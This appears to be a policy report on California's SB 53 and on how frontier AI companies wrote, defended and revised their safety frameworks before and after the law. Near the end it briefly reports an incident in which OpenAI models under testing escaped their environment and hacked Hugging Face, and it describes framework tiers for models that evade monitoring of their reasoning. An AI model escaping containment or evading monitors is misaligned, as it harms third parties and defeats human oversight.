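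The public record does not show who asked for each cut. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic provided technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet. Wiener's staff told the outlet they could not say who had been involved in individual edits. San Francisco Public Press later reported that a committee had withheld any records of direct communication with Wiener or his staff. The evidence of company influence is therefore weaker for these amendments than for SB 1047's, because Anthropic's written requests on that bill can be compared with its final text.

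Some changes made the bill stricter for companies. The July text required developers to "write, implement" and publish a protocol. By September it also required them to "comply with" the protocol, and the penalty clause specifically covered failure to do so. Bauer-Kahan's remarks suggest that this was always the intention, but the new wording was less ambiguous. Legislators also removed a 30-day period for companies to correct minor violations before facing a penalty.

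In the same weeks, legislators changed the list of subjects. They removed the items on reproducible tests and on which models a protocol excluded, and added internal governance, review of safeguards before release, and use of standards and best practices. Governance and pre-release review were already common in company frameworks, so these changes brought the list closer to what companies did. But the Seoul commitments and the European Code also covered governance, so legislators may not have taken that subject from the companies' documents. They also replaced the instruction to describe each subject "in specific detail" with one to describe how the developer "approaches" it, which gave companies more freedom over how much to disclose.

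### What the trade associations still wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet welcomed the less detailed bill but asked for more changes. In a letter quoted in the Assembly committee's September analysis, they objected that the bill covered large developers while exempting smaller ones with equally dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and quoted the working group's warning about thresholds based on developer size. Their larger members had an interest in competitors facing the same duties, but the argument had independent support.

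They also wanted the law to make clear that a developer was not responsible for a model that an unrelated company had substantially modified. They called the quarterly summaries unnecessary and worried that criminals or foreign governments might obtain them from OES. They argued that companies should not have to justify redactions, and that existing law already protected whistleblowers. They asked for more flexible incident deadlines and at least 60 days to correct a violation, and said that a $1 million fine was too much for what might be a paperwork error.

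The Legislature did not amend the bill again after September 5, so these requests failed. Most concerned either the penalties for breaking the law or duties that went beyond existing company practice, such as reporting to the state. The associations did not ask legislators to remove the framework requirement itself, and by then they disagreed with Wiener mainly about the duties and penalties that should accompany it.

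In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed treating companies that follow federal or international frameworks as compliant with state rules, San Francisco Public Press reported. SB 53 contains a much narrower version. OES may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident-reporting rules, but only if that standard is equivalent or stricter. The option does not extend to the framework duty or to international rules.

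### How best practices could influence the law

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". It also encourages developers to make their model reports at least as good as industry best practice, but says that they are "not required" to do so. The Legislature's draft findings in July said that developers had "committed to" creating protocols, while the final findings say that the major developers have established frameworks "as an industry best practice".

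These references could let companies influence what people expect of the law without any further vote. Suppose several leading developers begin asking outside experts to test their safeguards before every major release, and a standards body recommends the practice. Other developers would have to consider it when describing how they approach best practices, and critics could point out if they ignored it. Any developer that then wrote the practice into its framework would be legally required to follow it.

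Courts could also give these practices weight in cases brought under other laws. Transformer noted that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as an "industry standard" or "reasonable care". SB 53 does not create liability for harm, but it expressly leaves existing duties and remedies in place. Someone injured by an AI system might therefore use a competitor's stronger framework to argue that its developer was careless. This resembles the process Edelman described in employment law.

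But none of this forces a company to adopt a best practice. The company must only describe its approach, and it might explain that it considered a practice and rejected it. The Attorney General could argue that a company that incorporates no standards has not described how it approaches "incorporating" them. The committee's phrase "whether and how" favours the companies, since it suggests that legislators expected some of them to say they did not do something.

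The word "consensus" limits the clause further. A demanding practice at one developer is not an industry consensus, and a few large companies could keep it from becoming one by declining to adopt it. SB 53 does not specify how many companies must agree or who decides when they do, and no agency can settle the question by regulation. The Department of Technology can recommend changes to the definitions of covered models and developers, but the law gives it no role in deciding what a good framework contains.

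Best practices can also weaken. If the leading companies all dropped a safeguard, a developer could more easily argue that a framework without it matched the industry consensus. National and international standards might slow such a decline, because companies cannot rewrite them on their own. SB 53 also requires each developer to explain how it approaches those standards, but does not require it to follow them when industry practice falls short.

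## What companies and legislators said the frameworks were for

Anthropic described its framework early on as a prototype for regulation, and Wiener said that both his bills wrote companies' existing promises into law. OpenAI, which also had a framework, twice asked California to defer to rules made elsewhere. People lobbying over a bill choose the reasons most likely to win, so a statement is stronger evidence if the speaker made it before there was a bill, or lost something by making it.

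### Promises that regulation would replace

The seven companies that made commitments at the White House in July 2023 intended them to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The White House also called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

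The companies agreed to this before Wiener had published even an outline bill. Their agreement shows that all seven were willing to say publicly that regulation might replace their promises. It is weaker evidence of what they wanted, because the White House published the text and the companies stated only an intention, not a promise. A company could have accepted the wording because it was preparing for a law, or because it hoped the law would cover only "substantially the same issues".

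The provision is also vague about what would end the commitments. It doesn't specify whether a state law would count, and SB 53 covers only some of the same issues. The law and the commitments both deal with dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased models and public reporting. But the companies had also promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and to study bias and privacy.

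Some observers doubted the pledge from the start. Fortune (2023) quoted James Steyer of the non-profit Common Sense Media as saying that many technology companies had a history of breaking voluntary pledges "to act responsibly and support strong regulations". OpenAI, Google and Meta all made the White House commitments and objected to SB 1047 a year later, though they had never promised to support a particular law.

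### A prototype for regulation

Anthropic addressed several audiences, including legislators, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In the policy, Anthropic wrote that it was making a public commitment to establish "clear expectations and accountability". In the announcement, it told customers that the policy would not disrupt their use of Claude, and compared the policy to the safety testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product. It also hoped that laboratories would compete to solve safety problems, and that the policy would be "useful inspiration to policymakers".

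Some of the people who developed the idea wanted a law from the beginning. Paul Christiano said that California could hold laboratories accountable by "requiring such policies" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office released with SB 294, six days before Anthropic published the first such policy. Later that autumn, Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he did not consider voluntary adoption a substitute for regulation.

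In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, then called ARC Evals, explained how a voluntary policy could lead to a law. It called the policies a "testbed" in which companies would find out which tests and protections were practical, and outsiders would compare and criticise the results. Regulators could then start from working practices and hire people who had run them. METR expected outsiders to want higher standards than companies had set for themselves.

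METR also wrote that it did not intend the policies as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It revised that paragraph a month after publication because readers worried that it seemed to offer the policies as a good enough replacement. Although the disclaimer is partly a response to critics, it is still useful evidence, because METR was advising companies on these policies and had little to gain by telling them that their promises would not be enough.

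Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, spent part of 2023 encouraging companies to adopt such policies. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) argued that good regulation would be very hard to design, so it would help if someone made a first attempt and learned from its faults. He thought the eventual law should "almost certainly end up stricter" than companies' own rules. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Stricter rules could have cost both companies money, although they might have cost more for rivals that were less cautious.

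Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that, under this approach, governments might decide not to regulate, or might "simply enshrine" the voluntary policies in law and stop there. He thought the risk was fairly low. If the public wanted strong regulation, he argued, politicians would treat industry's rules as a minimum. If it did not, industry standards that included conditions for pausing would at least help. SB 53 came close to the outcome he had warned about, because it made companies' own frameworks binding without requiring conditions for a pause.

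Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the same position in November 2023. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, he said that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want governments to copy Anthropic's policy into law word for word, because it was a first attempt and probably had many faults. He hoped they would use the best parts of several companies' policies to build "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

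Anthropic's description of its policy as a prototype is some evidence that it was not trying to forestall a law, because it could not then easily cite the policy as a reason to have no law. The statement also came three months before SB 1047, though Wiener's outline bill was already public and Amodei was speaking to governments that had asked for such policies. One reader of the speech, among the critics who wanted AI development to stop, objected on the forum LessWrong that the approach still allowed a race towards human-level AI. Even a sincere prototype could therefore draw support away from a stricter law.

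Amodei also said that he had spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. If those were the months just before publication, the work began around June 2023, before the White House commitments and SB 294. That much senior time suggests the policy was more than a gesture. Regulation may still have been a concern, however, because several technology executives had already visited the White House in May.

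OpenAI and Google DeepMind presented their first frameworks as unfinished, not as final texts for legislators to copy. OpenAI marked its document "Beta", and Google DeepMind ended its own with a list of issues for later versions, as Karnofsky noted in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). OpenAI's framework also discussed planning which protections the company would need and by when, which would make sense with or without a law.

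By then Karnofsky had a rough timetable for turning such policies into law. Over the next one or two years, more companies would publish them and learn from using them. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow, then regulation once the practices had matured, perhaps as soon as two years later. He thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe specific commitments. Newsom signed SB 53 about a year after Karnofsky gave this timetable, without audits and before the formal standards he had expected to come first. But SB 53 let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, which was consistent with his caution about prescribing commitments too early.

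### Wiener's argument from existing commitments

Senator Scott Wiener used companies' promises to present SB 1047 as modest. When he introduced it in February 2024, he said that several large developers had already made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and safety testing. His office wrote in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that the bill would require "basic precautions, in line with industry-leading best practices". He told Lawfare that it was reasonable to ask large laboratories to do what they had repeatedly committed to doing. After the Legislature passed the bill, he called it a "light touch, commonsense measure" that codified those commitments, in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

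"Codifies" was a fair description of the written protocols and the safety tests, but it left out the audits, the shutdown requirement and the fines for companies that failed to comply.

After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". His two arguments were compatible, because a law requiring companies to keep their promises would add little burden if they already meant to keep them, and the public needed the law if they did not. But this assumes that the only burden of a legal duty is doing what it requires. A company that intends to keep its promises may still fear that a court will later decide it did not do enough.

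In the same statement, Wiener, who had an interest in crediting his own bill, said that the debate had forced major laboratories "to get specific" about the protections they could offer through policy and oversight. Anthropic's detailed proposals for amending SB 1047 support his claim, but they describe what Anthropic wanted from a law and do not show that the bill changed any company's framework.

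### Why companies with frameworks opposed SB 1047

A company can revise a voluntary promise when it learns something new. Anthropic called its first policy its "current best guess" and said that it would almost certainly need to change course quickly. If a company decides that the test it promised to use for biological risks is poor, it can publish a new version of its framework with a different test. SB 1047 also allowed companies to change their protocols, but if a model then contributed to a disaster, a court could have decided that the new test fell short of reasonable care. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the fine for a first violation could have reached $10 million, and the Attorney General could also have sought damages.

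A law can therefore be a heavy burden (K in the adoption condition) even when it requires what a company already does. A company's opposition to SB 1047 doesn't show whether its framework was sincere. A sincere company could have opposed the bill because of that burden, and a company that had published a framework to avoid a law would have opposed it too.

In its letter to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), OpenAI said that it supported federal regulation and listed three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. According to OpenAI, one would give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to computing and other research resources, and one would strengthen the AI workforce. OpenAI was asking California to leave the subject to Congress, but none of these bills, as described, would have required a developer to write a safety plan.

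OpenAI still had a reasonable argument, since 50 different state laws could be expensive to follow. Wiener accepted part of it. He said in KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills* that he would "love to have one unified, federal law", but that Congress had "not even come close" to passing one. Until it did, preferring federal law committed a company to very little.

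Anthropic also preferred federal rules but treated SB 1047 differently. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's August 2024 letter listed the bill's main benefits as transparency about safety and pressure on companies to invest in reducing risk. Amodei told Newsom that it was critical to have "some framework for managing frontier AI systems", even if SB 1047 was not the one. Anthropic repeated this argument after the veto in *The case for targeted regulation*, which presented the company's own policy as an example of rules that grow stricter as models become more capable. Its continued support for a law after Newsom had blocked the bill suggests that it was not only trying to avoid one.

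### What Anthropic and OpenAI said about SB 53

Anthropic asked for something very like SB 53's main requirement before it was in the bill. In its 2025 response to the working group's draft report, Anthropic pointed out that no company had to have a safety and security policy, "even one entirely of their choice", or describe it publicly, "and therefore not all companies do". It said that government could fix this in a "light-touch" way. The response shows that Anthropic wanted a law that would require other companies to have a policy but let each write its own. It doesn't prove that Wiener took the idea from Anthropic, because the working group had also favoured published safety plans and SB 1047 had included them.

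Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. This description was accurate for frameworks and model reports but too broad for the whole bill, because the requirements Anthropic listed included regular reports to the state, which were new to the companies.

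Anthropic also argued that, without a law, competition could lead laboratories to "dial back" their safety programmes, but it gave no example of a company that had done so. OpenAI's April 2025 clause about less careful rivals made this prediction more plausible.

The prediction was partly against Anthropic's interest, because it implied that voluntary programmes, including its own, might not survive competition. But Anthropic also stood to gain if its competitors could no longer cut back on theirs. It said the bill would create "a level playing field", a phrase the Office of Senator Scott Wiener also used later that month. A company might say this because it worried about a dangerous race or because it wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

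Anthropic endorsed the bill three days after the last amendments, by which time legislators had removed the audits and reduced the penalties, so the endorsement doesn't show that Anthropic would have supported the stricter July version. Anthropic asked for later improvements that would have added to its own duties, including more detail about tests and safeguards and a power for regulators to update the rules. But it did not ask for the audits back, although Amodei had spoken of "auditing regimes" in 2023.

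OpenAI had written to Newsom four weeks earlier. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. He wrote that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that national bodies could run tests that "a state simply cannot do" because the tests needed sensitive information and national security expertise.

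The proposal would have let a company sign the Code or make an agreement instead of meeting California's own requirements. Lehane did not say how California would check whether a company was complying. A company could have qualified without publishing its framework in full, which would have removed much of the public transparency that Wiener wanted from SB 53.

Lehane mentioned neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. He urged the state to protect start-ups from costly rules and from a "liability regime" that might drive them away, but by then SB 53 had no liability for harm and spared smaller start-ups. In its public summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" drawn from about 1,000 bills in state legislatures. That was a stronger argument, because even light state laws can be a burden if they conflict. (A year later, after cybersecurity incidents of its own, OpenAI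 asked California for more regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.)

By September 2025 the trade associations were divided over SB 53. CCIA, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce no longer opposed a framework requirement in itself, though CCIA's coalition had cited voluntary commitments in arguing against SB 1047. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

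### What the statements reveal about motives

A wish to forestall a California law explains OpenAI's two letters better than it explains OpenAI's decision to write a framework. In its 2024 letter, the company wanted federal action instead of a California law, and in its 2025 letter it wanted the European Code or a federal agreement instead. But OpenAI did not cite its own framework in either letter, which is modest evidence against the idea that it wrote the framework to forestall a law.

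The idea that Anthropic wrote its policy as a template for legislation fits its later statements better than its early ones. In 2023 Amodei wanted governments to learn from the policy, but he also wanted audits and outside oversight, which would have made the law stricter than the policy. By 2025 Anthropic was asking for a requirement that each company could meet with a policy of its own choice. It may have lowered its ambitions after SB 1047 failed, or come to prefer the lighter approach. Either way, its lobbying in 2025 is poor evidence of why it wrote the policy two years earlier.

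Anticipatory compliance has the least support. The strongest evidence for it is the provision about how long the White House commitments would last, which shows only that companies expected some kind of regulation. Anthropic did not present its policy as preparation for a California law, and neither of OpenAI's letters described its safety work that way. Their silence proves little, because a company that admitted to acting because a law was coming would look less principled and might encourage legislators to ask for more.

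Plenty of evidence supports the view that companies adopted the frameworks independently, but most of it consists of statements that any company would have reason to make. Amodei's account of the time he spent on his company's policy is better evidence, because he could have spent that time on other work. But a carefully written policy would also have been useful to a company that wanted to influence regulation.

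Public statements cannot show how likely each company privately thought a law was, or whether it would have published a framework without government interest. They also cannot show disagreements inside a company, or how much it wanted to raise its rivals' costs, attract researchers or reassure investors. Drafts, emails and board papers from 2023 would be better evidence on all of these points than anything the companies later told California officials.

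## How company frameworks changed after SB 53 became law

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document to satisfy SB 53 and kept their older framework as a separate voluntary policy. Google and Meta revised the frameworks they already had.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called Anthropic the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law. Anthropic said in its announcement that the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its "voluntary safety policy", describing what the company thought best practice should be even where that differed from the law.

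The table compares the new framework with version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Meet legal requirements | Set out Anthropic's own view of good practice |
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
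| Main content | Capability tiers, safeguards, protection of model weights, response to incidents | Upkeep of existing protections, public Risk Reports every three to six months, a list of safety goals |
| Rule for changes | SB 53 requires publication and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Anthropic promises to publish changes by the day they take effect, with a change log |
| Penalty for breaking it | Up to $1 million per violation | None of its own |

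The state's clearest power is over the compliance framework. The Attorney General could seek a penalty if Anthropic failed to protect its model weights as that framework describes, but would probably have no case if Anthropic published a Risk Report late, because Anthropic commits to those reports only in its voluntary policy.

But SB 53 can still apply to what Anthropic publishes under the voluntary policy. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted, and the prohibition also covers statements outside a compliance framework. Anthropic might therefore break the law by publishing a Risk Report that misled readers about a model's dangers, though not by failing to publish one.

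The Attorney General could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", because SB 53 defines that term by what a document contains, and the policy contains protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic could reasonably answer that it has published another document to serve as its framework. It also wrote in a footnote to version 3.0 that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to humanity's existence, and leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents.

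Anthropic said it separated its compliance framework from its voluntary policy so that the policy could stay focused on the measures it considered most important, instead of expanding to cover every legal obligation. A company that wanted to limit its liability would have done the same, since it can be fined for breaking promises in its legal framework but not for missing goals it has set elsewhere. The risks each document covers give some support to Anthropic's explanation. GovAI found that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all of these, so the state can enforce promises about them that are no longer in the voluntary policy.

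### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It separates the safety measures that Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic turned some earlier promises into recommendations, including the promise of security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing model weights. It also raised the point at which automated AI research triggers new measures. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and Anthropic promised to develop a case explaining how it had reduced such a model's risks to acceptable levels. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress,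 at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic kept all the protections it already had, so the changes weakened its promises about future models more than its current practice.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models that reach the new research threshold. In the first, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. The policy makes no such commitment if even one leading competitor is careless, a case Anthropic said was likely enough to prepare for.

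Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It also said that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards alone. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

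In the same announcement, Anthropic credited the policy with several successes. It said the policy had pushed staff to build better safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". It also said the principles behind these voluntary standards had "helped to inform" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Code. "A few months" is accurate for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind took eight months. The claim about legislation is modest and consistent with SB 53's findings, though Anthropic had an interest in making it while withdrawing the policy's best-known promise.

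In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund defended part of the change. The old policy already had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor recklessly building a model likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. From 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought it better for a company to admit that it would probably not pause than to keep promising a pause it would not carry out. They also pointed out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop work.

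They also had serious criticisms. Without the promise, Anthropic would face less public pressure if it released a model with unacceptable risks. Many people had believed the promise was firm, and Anthropic had not corrected them. Other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Outside experts have to review the new Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic would still largely be judging its own work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades companies, urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitment. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" across the industry.

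Williams and Freund also argued that if Anthropic really believed no company could solve the problem alone, it should lobby harder for regulation. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules that would require developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks and answer to a government agency with power to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would be more demanding than SB 53, which lets companies decide how much risk to accept.

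SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from changing its policy. In December the company had written that the law would ensure that voluntary commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It was referring to transparency commitments, such as publishing a framework and reports on new models, which it has kept and extended. It openly abandoned its promise to pause, publishing a long explanation the same day. Even if the voluntary policy had been its legal framework, that explanation would probably have satisfied SB 53. Anthropic's change log lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

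### OpenAI's new framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. (Microsoft has an older, unrelated document with the same name.) OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond the law, and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as both the company's framework under SB 53 and a public summary of the one it must have under the European Code.

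Until then the Preparedness Framework had probably been OpenAI's legal framework in California. When a watchdog group accused OpenAI in February of breaking its safety commitments, Fortune (2026) described those commitments as legally binding. If they were, the switch to a new document may have reduced the number of promises the state can enforce, and it may also have been a material change that required a justification. OpenAI explained the new framework's purpose in its announcement but did not list how it differed from the old one or say whether the old one had been legally binding.

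OpenAI's new document covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework did, including nuclear and radiological threats, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to influence elections or public opinion. OpenAI had removed manipulation from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. The new document now covers manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no thresholds for it. OpenAI still considers monitoring after release more useful than testing beforehand, so its practice may have changed little.

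For the other risks, OpenAI defined three tiers of capability. In the highest tier for cyberattacks, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. In the middle tier for loss of control, a model can reliably avoid detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory and likely to change.

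OpenAI's new framework is firmer than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in one respect. OpenAI says it does not release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The new framework makes no exception when a competitor has released a similar model without safeguards, whereas the Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in that situation. But OpenAI itself decides what level of risk is acceptable, partly through what it calls a "holistic judgment", so a prosecutor might struggle to prove a violation.

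Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI makes firm commitments where SB 53 requires them and uses looser wording where the law leaves the choice to companies. It promises to review the framework at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, as the law requires. The law requires companies only to describe their approach to outside testing, and OpenAI says that it "may" seek advice from independent experts. This wording could reflect an effort to avoid fines, or a wish to keep options open while testing methods are still changing.

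OpenAI's legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company decides whether to release a model. A court might therefore have to consult the Preparedness Framework, which is voluntary, to work out what OpenAI had promised in the binding document.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was restricting network access and permissions on its research systems. Constantin's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) attributed the rewrite to a July incident in which models under internal testing escaped their test environment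 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The incident explains this revision better than SB 53 does. The pause is evidence that a voluntary framework can still matter, because the Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for models at the Critical threshold, and SB 53 does not. But OpenAI might have paused after such an embarrassing incident even without a framework.

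### The other large developers

Meta made the most extensive revision to an existing framework. It renamed its Frontier AI Framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework and added loss of control to the two areas it already covered, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had followed its updated framework when testing Muse Spark, a model it released in April 2026.

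Much of what Meta added corresponds to duties in SB 53. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta promises a "preparedness report" for each major release, covering the risk assessment, test results, safeguards and reasons for release. Meta also says it will assess the risks of using its models internally and, "as appropriate", send summaries to the relevant authorities. It is developing a channel for employees to report violations anonymously and receive updates on their complaints. What they can report includes a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase that also appears in SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

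Some of these promises are vaguer than the law. SB 53 requires a company to publish its report by the time it releases the model, while Meta promises to do so "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", though the legal deadline still applies. Meta also made promises that go further than the law, such as publishing a description of how each frontier model should behave and then testing whether the model follows it.

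Meta's earlier framework cited the Seoul commitments in its statement of scope, but the new version's statement of scope doesn't mention them. The new version's introduction gives the framework's former title and says that Meta will review the framework every year, but doesn't give the reasons for these changes. SB 53 would require Meta to publish a justification if the earlier version was its legal framework when the law took effect, though Meta could have published one separately.

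Google kept one framework and revised it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, replaced version 3.0, which Google DeepMind had issued a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute credited the updated framework with covering manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) and internal use, although Google had already added internal use in September 2025, before SB 53 became law. But the institute complained that it was still unclear who at Google could stop a release without the approval of top executives.

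xAI updated its framework too, according to the institute, but its reviewers found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. That is a serious weakness, since such a link is the main purpose of a safety framework. It doesn't necessarily break SB 53, which requires only a description of the procedure.

METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with frameworks also included Microsoft and Amazon. All seven large developers had therefore published their first frameworks before the law took effect, though xAI finished its own only after the requirement was in the bill.

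The companies that had lacked frameworks still had none in mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute found none at the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, and told the French company Mistral to publish a full one. SB 53 may not apply to some of them because of its revenue and computing thresholds. Its supporters had hoped a law would get companies that had never made voluntary promises to adopt frameworks, but so far there is little sign of that among the best-known developers.

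### Scores before and after the law

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) provides a baseline. It scored the same twelve frameworks that METR had listed against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them.

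The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best existing framework on every criterion. This ceiling was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
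| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also left themselves discretion over important decisions, including whether to pause. Seven scored zero on internal audits. Several had weakened their promises in later versions, sometimes without a change log, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something new or lowered its standards. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, which directly addresses that last problem but not the vague thresholds.

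These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and the scoring involved some subjective judgment. Frontier AI is a much younger field than aviation, so low marks against aviation's standards are not surprising. The study is most useful for comparing companies with one another and with the peer ceiling.

The table compares the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks with those in its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December. These grades are the best available comparison over time.

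| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D+ | D |

Meta's grade improved, xAI's did not, and Google DeepMind's fell, which suggests that SB 53 neither mainly raised weak frameworks nor mainly kept strong ones in place. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn earlier promises to pause, although OpenAI's clause about competitors dates from before the law. The finding needs some qualification for Meta, whose new framework still says that it would develop or release a dangerous model only with tested safeguards in place.

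The grades are too rough to support firm conclusions. Alibaba Cloud rose from F to D- without publishing a framework, so a grade can change by that much for reasons other than a new framework. The seven reviewers chose their own weights, and one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a sponsor of both California bills. Anthropic's higher grade is also hard to interpret, because the reviewers praised its detailed framework and its commitment to outside audits but criticised its decision to drop the pause.

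The documents give stronger evidence that SB 53 encouraged some companies to separate binding promises from voluntary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this within five months of the law taking effect, and both said the new document was for legal compliance. Google and Meta did not, so a company can comply without splitting its framework. One advantage of the split for the public is that a company can set ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a fine. But if the company drops those goals, SB 53 doesn't require it to explain why.

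### Changes that European law could explain

European rules could explain many of the same revisions. The Future of Life Institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in both the United States and the European Union, and a company operating in both has good reason to write one document for both. METR (2025) published an example of such a document, marking which passages came from the European Code and which from SB 53. The main risks it covers are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

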